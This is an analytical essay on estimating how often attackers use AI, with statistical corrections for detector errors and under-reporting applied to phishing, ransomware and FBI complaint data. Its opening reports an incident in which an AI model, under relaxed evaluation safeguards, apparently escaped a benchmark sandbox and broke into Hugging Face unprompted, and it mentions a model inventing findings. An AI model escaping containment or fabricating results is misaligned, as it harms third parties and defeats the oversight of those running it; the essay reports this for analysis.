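On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, published a victim's account that did identify AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had entered through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and it had hired outside specialists and told the police.

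Most of this is strong evidence. The company admitted a break-in on its own systems and had a log of the attacker's actions. The attack appeared to use a known type of software for running AI agents, which is better evidence of AI use than speed and volume, since a conventional automated program could produce those too. The company had an interest in one part of the story. It said commercial AI models refused to analyse the log because the material looked like an attack, so it used a freely downloadable model instead. That was probably true, but it was also good publicity for a company whose business is hosting such models.

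Hugging Face said it didn't know which model the attacker had used, but suggested either a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or a downloadable model that had none. A few days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the incident as a sign of a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations.

The attacker turned out to be an OpenAI model. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the model broke out of its closed environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked Hugging Face without any human directing it. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* adds that the evaluation was approved, with safeguards deliberately relaxed. So Hugging Face was right that the attack involved AI, but both of its guesses about the model's origin were wrong.

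A likelihood ratio can't prevent this kind of mistake, because it compares only the explanations someone has thought of. The log made an AI agent far more likely than a human at a keyboard, but it was only weak evidence of whether a criminal had sent the agent. Most readers probably never treated that as a separate question. The incident is important evidence of what AI agents can do, but it doesn't belong in a count of criminals who use AI. Three months later, Forlini still mentioned it in an article about hackers' use of AI, in a passage that doesn't identify the attacker.

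### Four incidents compared

The table applies the criteria to these three cases and to GTG-1002. It combines the criteria on indicators and independent investigators into one row about who examined the evidence.

| | Autumn 2026 campaign | STAC6994 | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's logs or tools | Open control panels | Development system | Requests to Claude | Over 17,000 logged actions |
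| Victims' confirmation | Three companies, and nearly a fourth, of over 100 | Victim unnamed | Victims unnamed | Yes |
| Who examined the evidence | NorForge and Reuters | Sophos | Anthropic | Hugging Face and outside specialists |
| Attempts and successes | Over 1,200 sites, over 100 companies | Not given | About 30 targets, "a handful" of successes | One known victim |
| Admissions against interest | SharkNinja admitted the break-in | Attacker worked inside a customer's network | Claude invented some findings | Company admitted the break-in |
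| Evidence that an attacker chose to use AI | Strong | Strong | Good, but from one company | None, as the agent escaped from a test |
| Evidence of uplift | None | Expert's estimate of time saved | Expert's estimate of labour saved | Not applicable, as no human attacked |

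## Estimating the share of attacks that use AI

To judge a single report, a reader needs to know roughly how common AI use is. Estimating that requires checking many attacks in the same way. People have mostly tried this with email, because security companies collect millions of phishing and spam messages and software can examine every one. Even so, published estimates of the share that use AI range from under 1% to more than 80% for late 2024 and early 2025.

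Software that sorts emails into AI-written and human-written makes mistakes, so the share it flags as AI-written differs from the true share. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease, and their method of correcting for the test's errors works here too.

Sensitivity is the share of AI-written emails that the software flags, and specificity is the share of human-written emails that it leaves unflagged. If the specificity is 95%, the software wrongly flags 5% of human-written emails, and this share is its false-positive rate.

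### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The emails that a detector flags are a mixture of AI-written ones it caught and human-written ones it got wrong:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

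Suppose a detector flags 10% of a sample of emails, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share of AI-written emails is then 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. If the specificity is 0.90 instead, the estimate is zero, because the detector would flag 10% of the emails even if humans had written all of them. If this second detector flagged only 8%, the formula would give about −3%. A share can't be negative, so either chance has affected the sample or one of the error rates is wrong.

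When AI-written emails are rare, the detector can wrongly flag far more emails than it can miss. If 1% of 10,000 emails are AI-written, the detector with a specificity of 0.95 catches 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. The observed share is nearly six times the true one, and 86% of the flags are wrong. If half of the emails were AI-written, the same detector would miss 1,000 of them and wrongly flag 250 others, so the observed share would be too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true share is 20%.

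The error rates are estimates, and errors in the specificity matter much more than errors in the sensitivity when the true share is low. In the 6.7% example, raising the assumed specificity by one percentage point raises the estimate by 1.2 points, while raising the assumed sensitivity by one point lowers it by less than 0.1 points.

Suppose the 95% specificity came from a test on 200 human-written emails, ten of which the detector wrongly flagged. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 2.4% to 9%, so the true share could be between 1.4% and 9.8%. Testing the detector on 2,000 human-written emails would narrow that range to roughly 5.3% to 7.8%, but scanning another million emails would not narrow it. To account for uncertainty in the observed share, the sensitivity and the specificity together, an analyst can draw plausible values for all three at random,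 apply the correction, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is an interval for the true share.

### Emails from before ChatGPT

To measure specificity, researchers need emails that humans certainly wrote. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, used emails sent before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, from the archives of Barracuda, an email security company that took part in the study. Hardly any criminals can have used a language model to write emails before then, so the share of these emails that the detector flags is essentially its false-positive rate. If a few of these emails were AI-written, the measured rate is slightly too high and the corrected estimate of the AI-written share is slightly too low.

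The team analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They used three detection methods, which they also tested on emails they had generated with AI. All three methods showed a steady rise in AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise method, they estimated that by April 2025 AI had written at least 51% of spam and 14% of emails used in business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker typically asks someone senior in a company to transfer money.

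Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains how the researchers obtained the false-positive rate but doesn't give the number. The table below uses three possible rates. It treats the two estimates as raw shares of flagged emails and assumes that the detector never misses an AI-written email, which gives the lowest true share that each rate allows.

| False-positive rate | Lowest share of spam | Lowest share of business email compromise |
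|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 13.1% |
| 5% | 48.4% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 45.6% | 4.4% |

The detector's false positives have little effect on the spam estimate, but a false positive rate of 14% would reduce the estimate for business email compromise to zero.

Both figures are shares of emails, which can be very different from the share of criminals who use AI. Hao and colleagues found signs that attackers use AI to produce many versions of the same message. If one spammer in ten uses AI and sends nine times as many emails as each of the others, half of the spam will be AI-written. Spam also includes unwanted advertising, so the 51% is not a share of attacks. The researchers also found that attackers use AI to polish their wording, and a text detector can't reliably distinguish a criminal who asked a chatbot for a whole email from one who had it correct their English.

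### Why a detector's error rates change

A false-positive rate from 2022 is only useful in 2025 if human-written emails still look much the same to the detector. They may not, because ordinary people now use AI to write and correct their emails, as Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) describes. Criminals often copy genuine messages, so if a bank drafts a notice with a chatbot and a criminal copies it by hand, the detector may flag the copy even though the criminal didn't use AI. People may also pick up expressions from the AI-written text they read.

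If the false-positive rate for business email compromise had risen unnoticed from 1% to 5%, the lowest possible share would have fallen from 13.1% to 9.5%. The agreement between the three detectors doesn't rule this out, since a change in how people write could raise the false-positive rate of all three. Researchers could check each year by paying people to write new phishing emails without AI, though these people may not write like criminals.

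Sensitivity also changes, because newer models write differently from those that produced the detector's training examples. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* quotes a warning that reliable detection may become impossible as AI text grows more like human text. The correction's sensitivity + specificity − 1 term would then approach zero. A detector that flags 5% of AI-written emails and 5% of human-written ones will flag 5% of any sample, so its results contain no information about the true share.

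### Bounds when the sensitivity is unknown

Researchers can't measure sensitivity on criminals' real AI-written emails, because they don't know which ones those are. Emails that researchers generate are the best substitute, but a criminal may use another model or edit the result. The false-positive rate f still sets a lower bound on the true share, because no detector can catch more than all of the AI-written emails:

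lowest true share = (observed share − f) ÷ (1 − f)

For an upper bound, the analyst has to choose s, the lowest sensitivity that seems credible:

highest true share = (observed share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose f is 1% for business email compromise, where the observed share is 14%. If the detector catches at least half of the AI-written emails, the true share is between 13% and 27%. If it might catch only a fifth of them, the upper bound rises to 68%. If it might catch only 14%, AI could have written every email. The study is therefore good evidence that some of these fraudsters use AI, but weak evidence that most don't.

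Short emails widen the range further. In 2023 the security company Egress found that 44.9% of phishing emails had fewer than 250 characters and another 26.5% had fewer than 500. According to Help Net Security's *LLMs lower the barrier for entry into cybercrime*, Egress concluded that AI detectors would work unreliably or not at all on these emails, which made up 71.4% of the total. If a perfect detector found that AI had written half of the other 28.6%, the share for all phishing emails could still be anything from 14% to 86%, depending on how many of the short ones AI wrote.

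### What the security companies count

Security companies' estimates differ in what they sample and what they call AI use, as well as in how often they make mistakes.

| Source | Sample | How it recognised AI | Error rates | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Malicious and unsolicited emails, results for April 2025 | Three text detectors | Tested on pre-ChatGPT emails and the team's own AI-written ones | AI-written text | At least 51% of spam, 14% of business email compromise |
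| Mimecast | 2,000 emails a month, harmless and malicious, January 2022 to March 2025 | Text detector | None given | AI-written text | Up to 10% |
| Hoxhunt, early 2025 | 386,000 malicious emails | Not described | None given | Emails "fully crafted" by AI | 0.7% to 4.7% |
| Hoxhunt, 2026 | Phishing emails, November 2025 to January 2026 | Signs in the design, wording and code | None given | Possible AI help with the email or its landing page | 4%, 56% and 40% |
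| KnowBe4, 2025 | Phishing emails, September 2024 to February 2025 | Not described with the figure | None given with the figure | "Some use of AI" | 82.6% |
| KnowBe4, 2026 | Phishing attacks over about six months | Not described with the figure | None given with the figure | "AI driven" attacks | 85.8% |

Mimecast, which sells email security, trained its detector on 70,000 human-written emails and 17,000 written by five language models (*How ChatGPT Upended Email*, 2024, since updated). It gives the same two totals for its test data, so the detector may have been tested on emails it had already seen, which usually makes error rates look too low. The 10% is a share of email in general, not of attacks. Yet Digitalisation World's *Over two-thirds of cybersecurity breaches linked to human error*, which summarises Mimecast's findings for the second half of 2024, lists "12% AI-written emails"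 as an example of what attackers do with AI.

The 10% is still useful for comparison. If AI writes nearly a tenth of all email, a 14% share for business email compromise would mean these fraudsters use AI only slightly more than other email senders. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different detectors.

Verizon's 2025 report also found a fairly low share of malicious emails with AI-generated text. According to the internet-intelligence company DomainTools, the report showed that share doubling over two years, from about 5% to about 10%. (CIO Dive gives the period as one year.) ChatGPT had only just come out two years earlier, so much of the original 5% may have been false positives. If all of it was, the true share rose from zero to about 5%, and the doubling is mostly a product of the detector's mistakes. Decarne's *Findings from the 2026 Verizon DBIR that should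 shape your defenses* attributes a doubling of this kind to data from Anthropic. That is probably a mix-up, since the data Anthropic gave Verizon described banned accounts, not emails.

### Hoxhunt's December surge

Hoxhunt, which trains employees to recognise phishing, studies emails that a company's filters let through and an employee then reported. Its early figure of 0.7% to 4.7% covers only emails written entirely by AI. Cartier concedes in *AI Phishing Attacks* that emails only improved by AI are nearly impossible to track.

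Baker and Cartier (2026) use a broader definition in the newer analysis, *Phishing Trends Report*. They counted emails with signs of AI help in the message or on the web page it led to. The signs included neat labels in the underlying code, emojis next to instructions, boxes with a thick left border, rounded corners and polished grammar. The share with such signs was 4% in November 2025, 56% in December and 40% in January. In their methodology, Baker and Cartier describe these emails as "possibly" made with generative AI, but in the summary they call them "AI-generated".

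The low figure for November limits how many false positives there can be, even though many ordinary marketing emails also have rounded corners and good grammar. Hoxhunt found these signs in only 4% of phishing emails that month. Assuming the signs are at least as common in AI-made phishing emails as in human-made ones, the false-positive rate was at most about 4%. The lower bound on the AI-made share is then (0.56 − 0.04) ÷ 0.96, or 54%, for December and about 38% for January. The November sample was smaller, but even if it contained only 100 emails, the lower bound for December would still be about 51%.

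Phishing emails arrive in campaigns, which weakens this reasoning. Many criminals buy ready-made kits, and one popular kit could put the same template into thousands of emails. If a human designer made a template with rounded corners and neatly labelled code, and criminals started using it widely in December, the false-positive rate would jump that month. Even if AI did make the template, the surge might come from one developer who used AI and hundreds of customers who didn't. A sample of 1,000 emails from 20 campaigns is closer to 20 observations than to 1,000. The drop to 40% in January would fit a few large campaigns ending, though Baker and Cartier found that AI-made phishing stayed common into 2026.

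The "14x surge" in Hoxhunt's announcement is even less certain than the shares. If the false-positive rate was 3%, the true share rose from about 1% to 55%, a 53-fold increase. If it was 4%, the true share in November was zero, so the ratio is undefined.

### KnowBe4's 80% and above

KnowBe4 sells security training and email filtering, and its figures are the highest. Its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) puts the share of phishing emails that used AI at 73.8% for 2024 and 82.6% for the five months to mid-February 2025. The 2026 edition puts the share at 85.8%, but describes the emails as "AI driven" instead of showing "some use of AI". The chapters that present these figures don't identify a detector or give the number of emails or an error rate, so nobody can apply the correction to them.

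Suppose AI had written only 20% of the emails and KnowBe4's method caught every one. To reach KnowBe4's figure of 82.6%, the method would also have to flag 78% of the human-written emails. A text detector with that error rate would fail a test on emails from 2022. More likely, KnowBe4 counts something broader than AI-written text, such as research on victims or variation between copies of an email.

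KnowBe4 calls a campaign polymorphic if its emails are nearly identical but differ in small details, and it found some use of AI in 90.9% of emails with polymorphic features in 2024. Its examples include subject lines that end in random characters, which a simple script could add. If KnowBe4 treats such variation as a sign of AI, it makes the same mistake as the withdrawn ransomware paper, which seems to have counted almost any automation as AI.

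KnowBe4's figures for past years have also changed. It now puts the AI share for 2024 at 80%, according to The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026), up from the 73.8% it originally published. It may have switched from counting emails to counting campaigns. The 2025 report gives the share of phishing attacks with polymorphic features in 2024 as 76.4%, although no month in its chart is above 74.3%. The 2026 report gives 56.9% for the same year, which is close to the average of the monthly figures in the 2025 chart.

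None of this shows that 85.8% is too high. If "some use of AI" includes any help at any stage, the true share could well be that high by 2026, when so many people use chatbots for ordinary writing. But the figure is only weak evidence that the share is that high.

If the false-positive rate was no higher than 10%, the tested evidence for April 2025 supports an AI share of at least 45% for the spam that Hao and colleagues studied and at least 4% for business email compromise. Neither share has a firm upper bound. Hoxhunt's samples suggest that AI helped to make at least a third to a half of the phishing emails its users reported around the turn of the year, provided that a few human-made templates didn't cause the surge. That share doesn't measure whether the emails worked any better.

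### Why this doesn't work for malware and break-ins

A detector for malicious code would need the same two tests. Malware from before 2022 could serve as the human-written examples, but AI-written code is harder to identify in the programs that investigators find. Compiling a program into machine instructions usually removes the comments and many of the names that might show that a model wrote it.

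Analysts have some promising signs for recognizing malicious code written by AI. In August 2025, Microsoft detected a phishing campaign that hid its malicious code in an image file. According to Sublime Security, Microsoft's AI security tool identified five kinds of evidence that a language model had written the code, including very long descriptive names and an over-engineered structure. To turn such signs into an estimate, analysts would have to count how often they appear in human-written malware and in code that criminals are known to have produced with AI. I know of no validated test of this kind for malware.

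Break-ins are harder still, because AI use often leaves no trace. With the error rates from the worked example at the beginning (a sensitivity of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%), investigators would report AI in 1.8% of all the detected attacks, and the correction gives the right answer:

true share = (0.018 − 0.01) ÷ (0.05 − 0.01) = 20%

The estimated share of attacks that use AI is about 9% if the false-positive rate is 1.5% and 29% if it is 0.5%, and nobody knows investigators' error rates to within half a percentage point.

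Surveys of breached companies have the same problem, because they rely on each company's opinion of whether AI was involved. IBM reports that the share of malicious breaches that were "AI-enabled" rose by 56% in a year, which implies an increase from about 16% to 25%. Suppose AI played a part in 10% of breaches in both years, and companies recognised it half the time. The reported share would still rise that much if companies wrongly blamed AI for 12% of the other breaches in the first year and 22% in the second. A year of news about AI-powered hackers could plausibly have that effect.

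## Correcting for incidents that are never detected or published

Correcting for a detector's mistakes only helps with emails and attacks that somebody examined. An attack never reaches the analyst if nobody noticed it or the victim kept quiet. The analyst can't use the number of known attacks to work out how many are missing.

Estimating the number of attacks and the reporting rate separately requires information beyond the incident counts. Collecting more counts of the same kind doesn't help, because they depend only on the product of the two. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) points out that one can always fit the counts by assuming that every event was reported.

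### Adding a reporting rate

Epidemiologists often describe the problem as a model with two steps:

true number of incidents: y ~ Poisson(λ)

reported number: z ~ Binomial(y, p)

Here λ is the average number of incidents in a period, and p is the chance that any one of them gets reported. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events, and the binomial describes how many of them pass the filter. Two results follow:

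z ~ Poisson(λp)

y − z ~ Poisson(λ(1 − p))

The first shows that the reported count depends only on the product λp, so the count alone cannot be used to estimate λ and p separately. The second gives the likely number of missing incidents if λ and p are known.

Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, used this model to estimate tuberculosis cases in 557 regions of Brazil. They needed a prior for the average reporting rate, a distribution expressing what people knew about the rate before looking at the counts. Other studies had estimated the national detection rate at 91%, 84% and 87% in three successive years. They also let the reporting rate vary with how promptly patients in each region began treatment, which they treated as a sign of how well the local health service tracked the disease.

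The analyst has to decide whether a factor like this affects the disease or only the reporting, because the model can't distinguish between the two. In simulations with 50 observations, Brennan and colleagues couldn't even establish whether a factor made reporting more or less likely. Cyberattacks would raise the same difficulty, since a company that spends more on security may suffer fewer break-ins and also detect a larger share of them.

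For ransomware, the best check on reporting is still the FBI's secret access to the Hive gang, which suggested that 20% of victims had reported their attacks. If investigators had checked 100 such victims and found 20 reports, the 95% interval for the reporting rate would run from about 13% to 29%. If police then received 100 reports about similar gangs, the true number of attacks would probably be between 350 and 750. Even with 10,000 reports, the top of the range would be about twice the bottom, because the estimate of the reporting rate would still come from only 100 victims.

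The check also has to count the same thing as the reports. *Lockbit, a study in public health* asks whether public counts of the LockBit gang's victims were as low as a quarter of the true number, or whether the gang generated more than one key per victim. If it did, comparing keys with victims would make the public counts look much less complete than they were.

Some statisticians have tried to estimate the reporting rate from a series of counts alone, using how each period's count depends on earlier ones. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows that constant under-reporting can produce the same pattern as full reporting of events whose influence lasts longer. The estimated rate therefore depends on which model the analyst assumes.

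There seems to be no published reporting rate for AI-assisted attacks, but researchers could estimate one from attackers' own records. NorForge found more than 100 companies whose websites AI agents had apparently entered in autumn 2026. Researchers would need to ask each company whether, before anyone contacted it, it had detected the break-in, recognised the AI and told anyone. The answers would give estimates of d, r and q in the formula at the start, though only for attackers careless enough to leave their control panels open.

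### Using the overlap between lists

Capture–recapture means estimating the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists of its members. Suppose the police have a list of 120 incidents and a security company has a list of 90, with 30 incidents on both. The police list contains a third of the company's incidents. If it also contains a third of all incidents, there must be 360:

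estimated total = (120 × 90) ÷ 30 = 360

The two lists together contain 180 different incidents, so another 180 are on neither, for a total of 360. The 95% interval for that total is roughly 270 to 440, accounting only for random error.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this calculation. The population stays the same while people compile the lists, every member has the same chance of appearing on a given list, appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other, and nobody makes mistakes when matching them. Lists of cyberattacks can easily violate these assumptions:

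| What happens | List A | List B | On both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 120 | 90 | 30 | 360 | 360 |
| B copies another 30 incidents from A | 120 | 120 | 60 | 240 | 360 |
| The lists cover different victims | 120 | 90 | 18 | 600 | 360 |
| The analyst misses 10 matches | 120 | 90 | 20 | 540 | 360 |
| Criminals invented 20 of A's incidents | 120 | 90 | 30 | 360 | 300 |

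In the table's example of lists that cover different victims, there are 180 attacks on large companies and 180 on small ones. List A has 100 of the attacks on large companies and 20 of those on small ones, while list B has 18 and 72. We would expect about 10 attacks on large companies and 8 on small ones to be on both lists. Here we can correct the error by making a separate estimate for each size of company, which gives 100 × 18 ÷ 10 = 180 attacks on large companies and 20 × 72 ÷ 8 = 180 on small ones.

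Invented incidents are a particular danger with leak sites. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* recorded 7,419 ransomware attacks in 2025, but victims had confirmed only 1,173 of them.

Lists that tend to include the same conspicuous incidents make the estimated total too low, just as lists that copy each other do. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes a 1998 example in which researchers estimated the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines. They knew their estimate would be too low if the engines tended to find the same pages. A later analysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find gave a figure about 2.5 times as high.

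The overlap between incident lists cannot account for incidents that had no chance of appearing on any list. This is a serious limit when studying attackers' use of AI, because much of that use leaves no trace in a victim's network.

### Ransomware in the Netherlands

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to attacks on Dutch businesses from 2019 to 2022. It used police reports, cases from the country's leading incident-response company and the names of victims on leak sites. Matching the names left 477 different attacks.

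With three lists, an analyst no longer has to assume that each pair is independent. Grouping the attacks by which lists they appear on gives seven observed groups, plus an eighth group of attacks that appear on none. The model describes the logarithm of each group's expected size as a sum of terms for single lists and pairs of lists. It can't include a term for all three lists together, because then the data wouldn't determine the size of the eighth group.

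The estimate depends heavily on which lists are used. For medium-sized companies, the simple two-list formula gives 105 attacks from the police and incident-response lists, 113 from the police list and leak sites, and 221 from the incident-response list and leak sites. The last estimate is based on only two companies that were on both lists. The preferred model, which uses all three lists and all company sizes together, gives 219.

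| Company size | On at least one list | Preferred estimate | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 250 employees | 57 | 138 | 129–226 |
| 51–250 employees | 88 | 219 | 199–362 |
| Up to 50 employees | 332 | 2,705 | 1,083–12,310 |

About 40% of the attacks on large and medium-sized companies therefore appeared on at least one list. The paper's abstract calls this the share that victims reported to the police, but the police list had only about 35% of the attacks in each group (48 of an estimated 138 on large companies and 75 of an estimated 219 on medium-sized ones).

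Meurs and colleagues consider the estimate for small companies unreliable, and a calculation shows why. If every pair of lists may be dependent, the estimated number of missing attacks is:

(attacks on all three lists × the three counts of attacks on one list only) ÷ (the three counts of attacks on exactly two lists)

For small companies alone, the estimate is (5 × 293 × 12 × 15) ÷ (4 × 1 × 2), or nearly 33,000. The 1 stands for the one company that was on the police list and a leak site but not on the incident-response list. If there had been two such companies, the estimate would have been half as large.

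The paper also reports close agreement with a survey by the Dutch statistics office, which seems too generous. The estimated yearly risk for a large company was 1.3%, compared with an average of 3.2% in the survey, and for a medium-sized company it was 0.6%, compared with 1.9%. The paper argues that the survey's results fall within its confidence intervals, but those intervals appear to cover only the unobserved attacks, added up over four years, while the survey's figures are for single years. The capture–recapture estimates may be too low because some attacks were conspicuous enough to reach every list. The survey's figures may be too high because companies may have included failed attempts and attacks on their suppliers, so the true risk could easily lie between the two estimates.

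### A fall that may have been a rise

Dutch police and security companies now compare their ransomware cases every year. *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2024* (2025), from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists 45 cases from incident-response companies and 101 from the police, with 25 in common, for a total of 121 different attacks. For the following year, the NCSC's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2025* lists 40 company cases and 65 police cases, with 13 in common, for a total of 92.

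The number of known attacks fell by 24%, but the two-list formula gives a rise of 10%, from 182 attacks in 2024 to 200 in 2025. The results differ because the police knew about 56% of the incident-response companies' cases in 2024 but only 33% in 2025. Police reports may have fallen because victims became less willing to go to the police, not because there were fewer attacks.

The evidence for a rise is weak too. The lists share only 13 cases, so the 95% interval for 2025 runs from roughly 120 to 260. The organisations also share their data anonymously, so NCSC can't fully check for duplicates. If three matches were missed in 2025, the estimate drops from 200 to 163, which would mean a fall instead of a rise. We can't tell from these lists whether attacks became more or less common, but the raw counts alone would have given no reason to doubt that attacks fell.

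Based on an earlier version of the study by Meurs and colleagues, NCSC suggests that the true number is two to three times as high for larger organisations and up to ten times as high for small ones. These multipliers give a sense of the scale but can't correct the trend, because multiplying both years' counts by the same number leaves the 24% fall unchanged.

Nobody could yet do the same for AI-assisted attacks from public lists, because most investigators don't name the victims. Even with names, the lists might cover different periods. Gambit Security's count of attacks with the AI program Cairn covers 10 to 15 September 2026, while NorForge's begins on 25 September. An attack in the first period could not appear in the second count, so finding no victims in common would not help estimate the total.

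### How much would detection have to change?

Without a reporting rate or a second list, an analyst can still ask how much reporting would have to change to explain a trend. This approach would suit Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, in which the share with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

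It is easiest to work with odds:

odds in the data = true odds × (chance that a riskier account enters the data ÷ chance that another account does)

The odds that an account was in the riskier group rose 2.5-fold, from 0.50 (33.5 ÷ 66.5) to 1.28 (56.1 ÷ 43.9). If attackers didn't change, riskier accounts must have become 2.5 times as likely to enter the data, relative to the others. If detection had improved by the same factor for both groups, the odds would have stayed the same.

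Smaller changes explain part of the rise:

| Rise in riskier accounts' relative chance of entering | Second-half share after correction |
|---|---|
| None | 56.1% |
| 1.5-fold | 46.0% |
| 2-fold | 39.0% |
| 2.5-fold | 33.8% |
| 3-fold | 29.9% |

The corrected shares are comparable with the 33.5% in the first half, so a threefold change would mean attackers had become slightly less risky.

If the other accounts' chance of entering stayed the same, a 2.5-fold change requires the riskier accounts' chance to have started at 40% or less, because it can't end up above 100%. Much misuse probably goes unnoticed, so this limit doesn't rule the explanation out. The change could also come from both groups. If the riskier accounts' chance rose from 20% to 35%, while the others' fell from 20% to 14% because investigators concentrated on serious cases, the relative chance would rise 2.5-fold.

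The data include only banned accounts with detailed records. Attackers who use AI agents probably leave more detail, and 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. If the use of agents grew during the year, more of the riskier accounts might have had records detailed enough to include. However, Guru and colleagues found almost no difference in risk between users of the chatbot, the coding agent and direct programming access.

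Anthropic changed its classifiers in response to the study's findings, so most of the changes probably came too late to affect the study's data. The shift in the data towards work inside victims' networks could have occurred because attackers changed, or because Anthropic became better at finding the ones who already did such work.

Allowing for chance, the required change in detection is a little smaller. If the accounts were split evenly between the two halves, the 95% interval for the rise in the odds is about 1.9-fold to 3.4-fold, so a twofold change might be enough.

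Scoring could have changed as well. If detection had stayed the same, a change in scoring could explain the whole rise only if a third of the accounts that would once have scored as low-risk now scored higher. If detection had changed 1.5-fold, less than a quarter of them would be enough. A 2.5-fold change in detection within six months seems large, but moderate changes in detection and scoring together are quite believable. The best guess is probably that attackers did become riskier, but by less than the published increase. Anthropic could test this by applying its latest classifiers and scoring rules to its stored records from the first half of the year.

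### Why totals jump around

Knowing the reporting rate helps much less with estimating total losses than with estimating the number of attacks, because the loss estimate can depend heavily on whether one victim reports. Suppose that every year 1,000 attacks cost $10,000 each and one costs $50 million, for a total of $60 million. Each victim has a 20% chance of reporting, and the analyst correctly multiplies the reported losses by five. In four years out of five, the victim that lost $50 million doesn't report, and the estimate is about $10 million. In the fifth, that victim reports, and the estimate is about $260 million. The estimates average $60 million, but none is close to that. Someone comparing two years could see estimated losses rise 26-fold even though the attacks hadn't changed.

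Something like this seems to happen in the FBI's figures. Ransomware losses reported by people over 60 went from $635,548 in 2023 to $43,199 in 2024 and then to $5.6 million in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, losses rose 131-fold, while complaints rose only from 208 to 358.

Only 63 of the 2,386 complaints about copyright and counterfeiting mention AI, but they account for $10.1 million of the $26.7 million lost. That is about $160,000 per complaint, compared with $7,000 for the rest. A few very large claims are the most likely reason, and if those victims hadn't mentioned AI, the AI-related losses in this category would have almost disappeared. A yearly report would be easier to interpret if it gave the median loss and listed the largest losses separately.

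### How the FBI labels complaints

Complaints that the FBI labels "AI related" account for $893 million in losses, which is 4.3% of all reported losses, though they make up 2.2% of complaints. Investment scams account for about a fifth of the labelled complaints and 71% of the labelled losses.

The FBI uses the label only for tracking, as a descriptor added to a complaint's main crime type. Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and assign crime types and losses, and these can change as an investigation proceeds. People may file more than once, and complaints made directly to the FBI's field offices aren't included.

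The descriptor is supposed to be available only after someone selects a crime type, but the crime types in the table of AI references add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints. The other 8,868 (40%, compared with 24% for complaints in general) are unaccounted for. Some of them could involve ransomware, so the count of 16 AI-related ransomware complaints may be too low even as a count of victims who mentioned AI.

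Business email compromise allows a rough check on how often victims notice AI. Only 135 of 24,768 such complaints, about 0.5%, are labeled as involving AI. Hao and colleagues estimated that AI had written 14% of the emails used in these frauds in April 2025. If AI also played a part in 14% of the frauds behind the complaints, and every label is correct, only about 4% of the victims of AI-assisted fraud mentioned AI. If false positives inflated the email detector's estimate and the true share was 4.4%, about 12% did. The comparison is loose, because most fraudulent emails fail and never lead to a complaint. Still, it suggests that the FBI's count misses most AI-assisted frauds of this kind.

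Awareness may also differ between groups. The label appears on 2.7% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger and on 1.6% of those from people over 60. Younger people may recognise AI more readily, but they also report different crimes.

### What mandatory reporting would add

Complaints to the FBI are voluntary, but a US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), will require many companies to report. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to tell CISA about substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). CISA has since sent the final rule to the White House budget office (Wiley Rein, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*), where it was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands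 Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

CISA has added details from MITRE ATT&CK to its incident form. This should make reports easier to compare, but ATT&CK mostly describes what attackers did, so it classifies the use of a stolen password the same way whether a person or an AI agent used it.

The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The final report must describe the type of threat or the likely root cause, but the directive doesn't specifically require information about AI. Lawmakers adopted it in 2022, the same year as the American law, when few people thought of chatbots as tools for hackers.

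The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It defines these incidents by their consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so many ordinary break-ins and frauds would not qualify.

British organisations must tell the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, about breaches of personal data that put people at risk. The regulator's records include a count of ransomware incidents. The Record's *Ransomware attacks hit record level in UK, according to neglected official data* found no British government department that had publicly cited this count, although victims had no duty to report ransomware to the police. The count doesn't show how many incidents involved AI.

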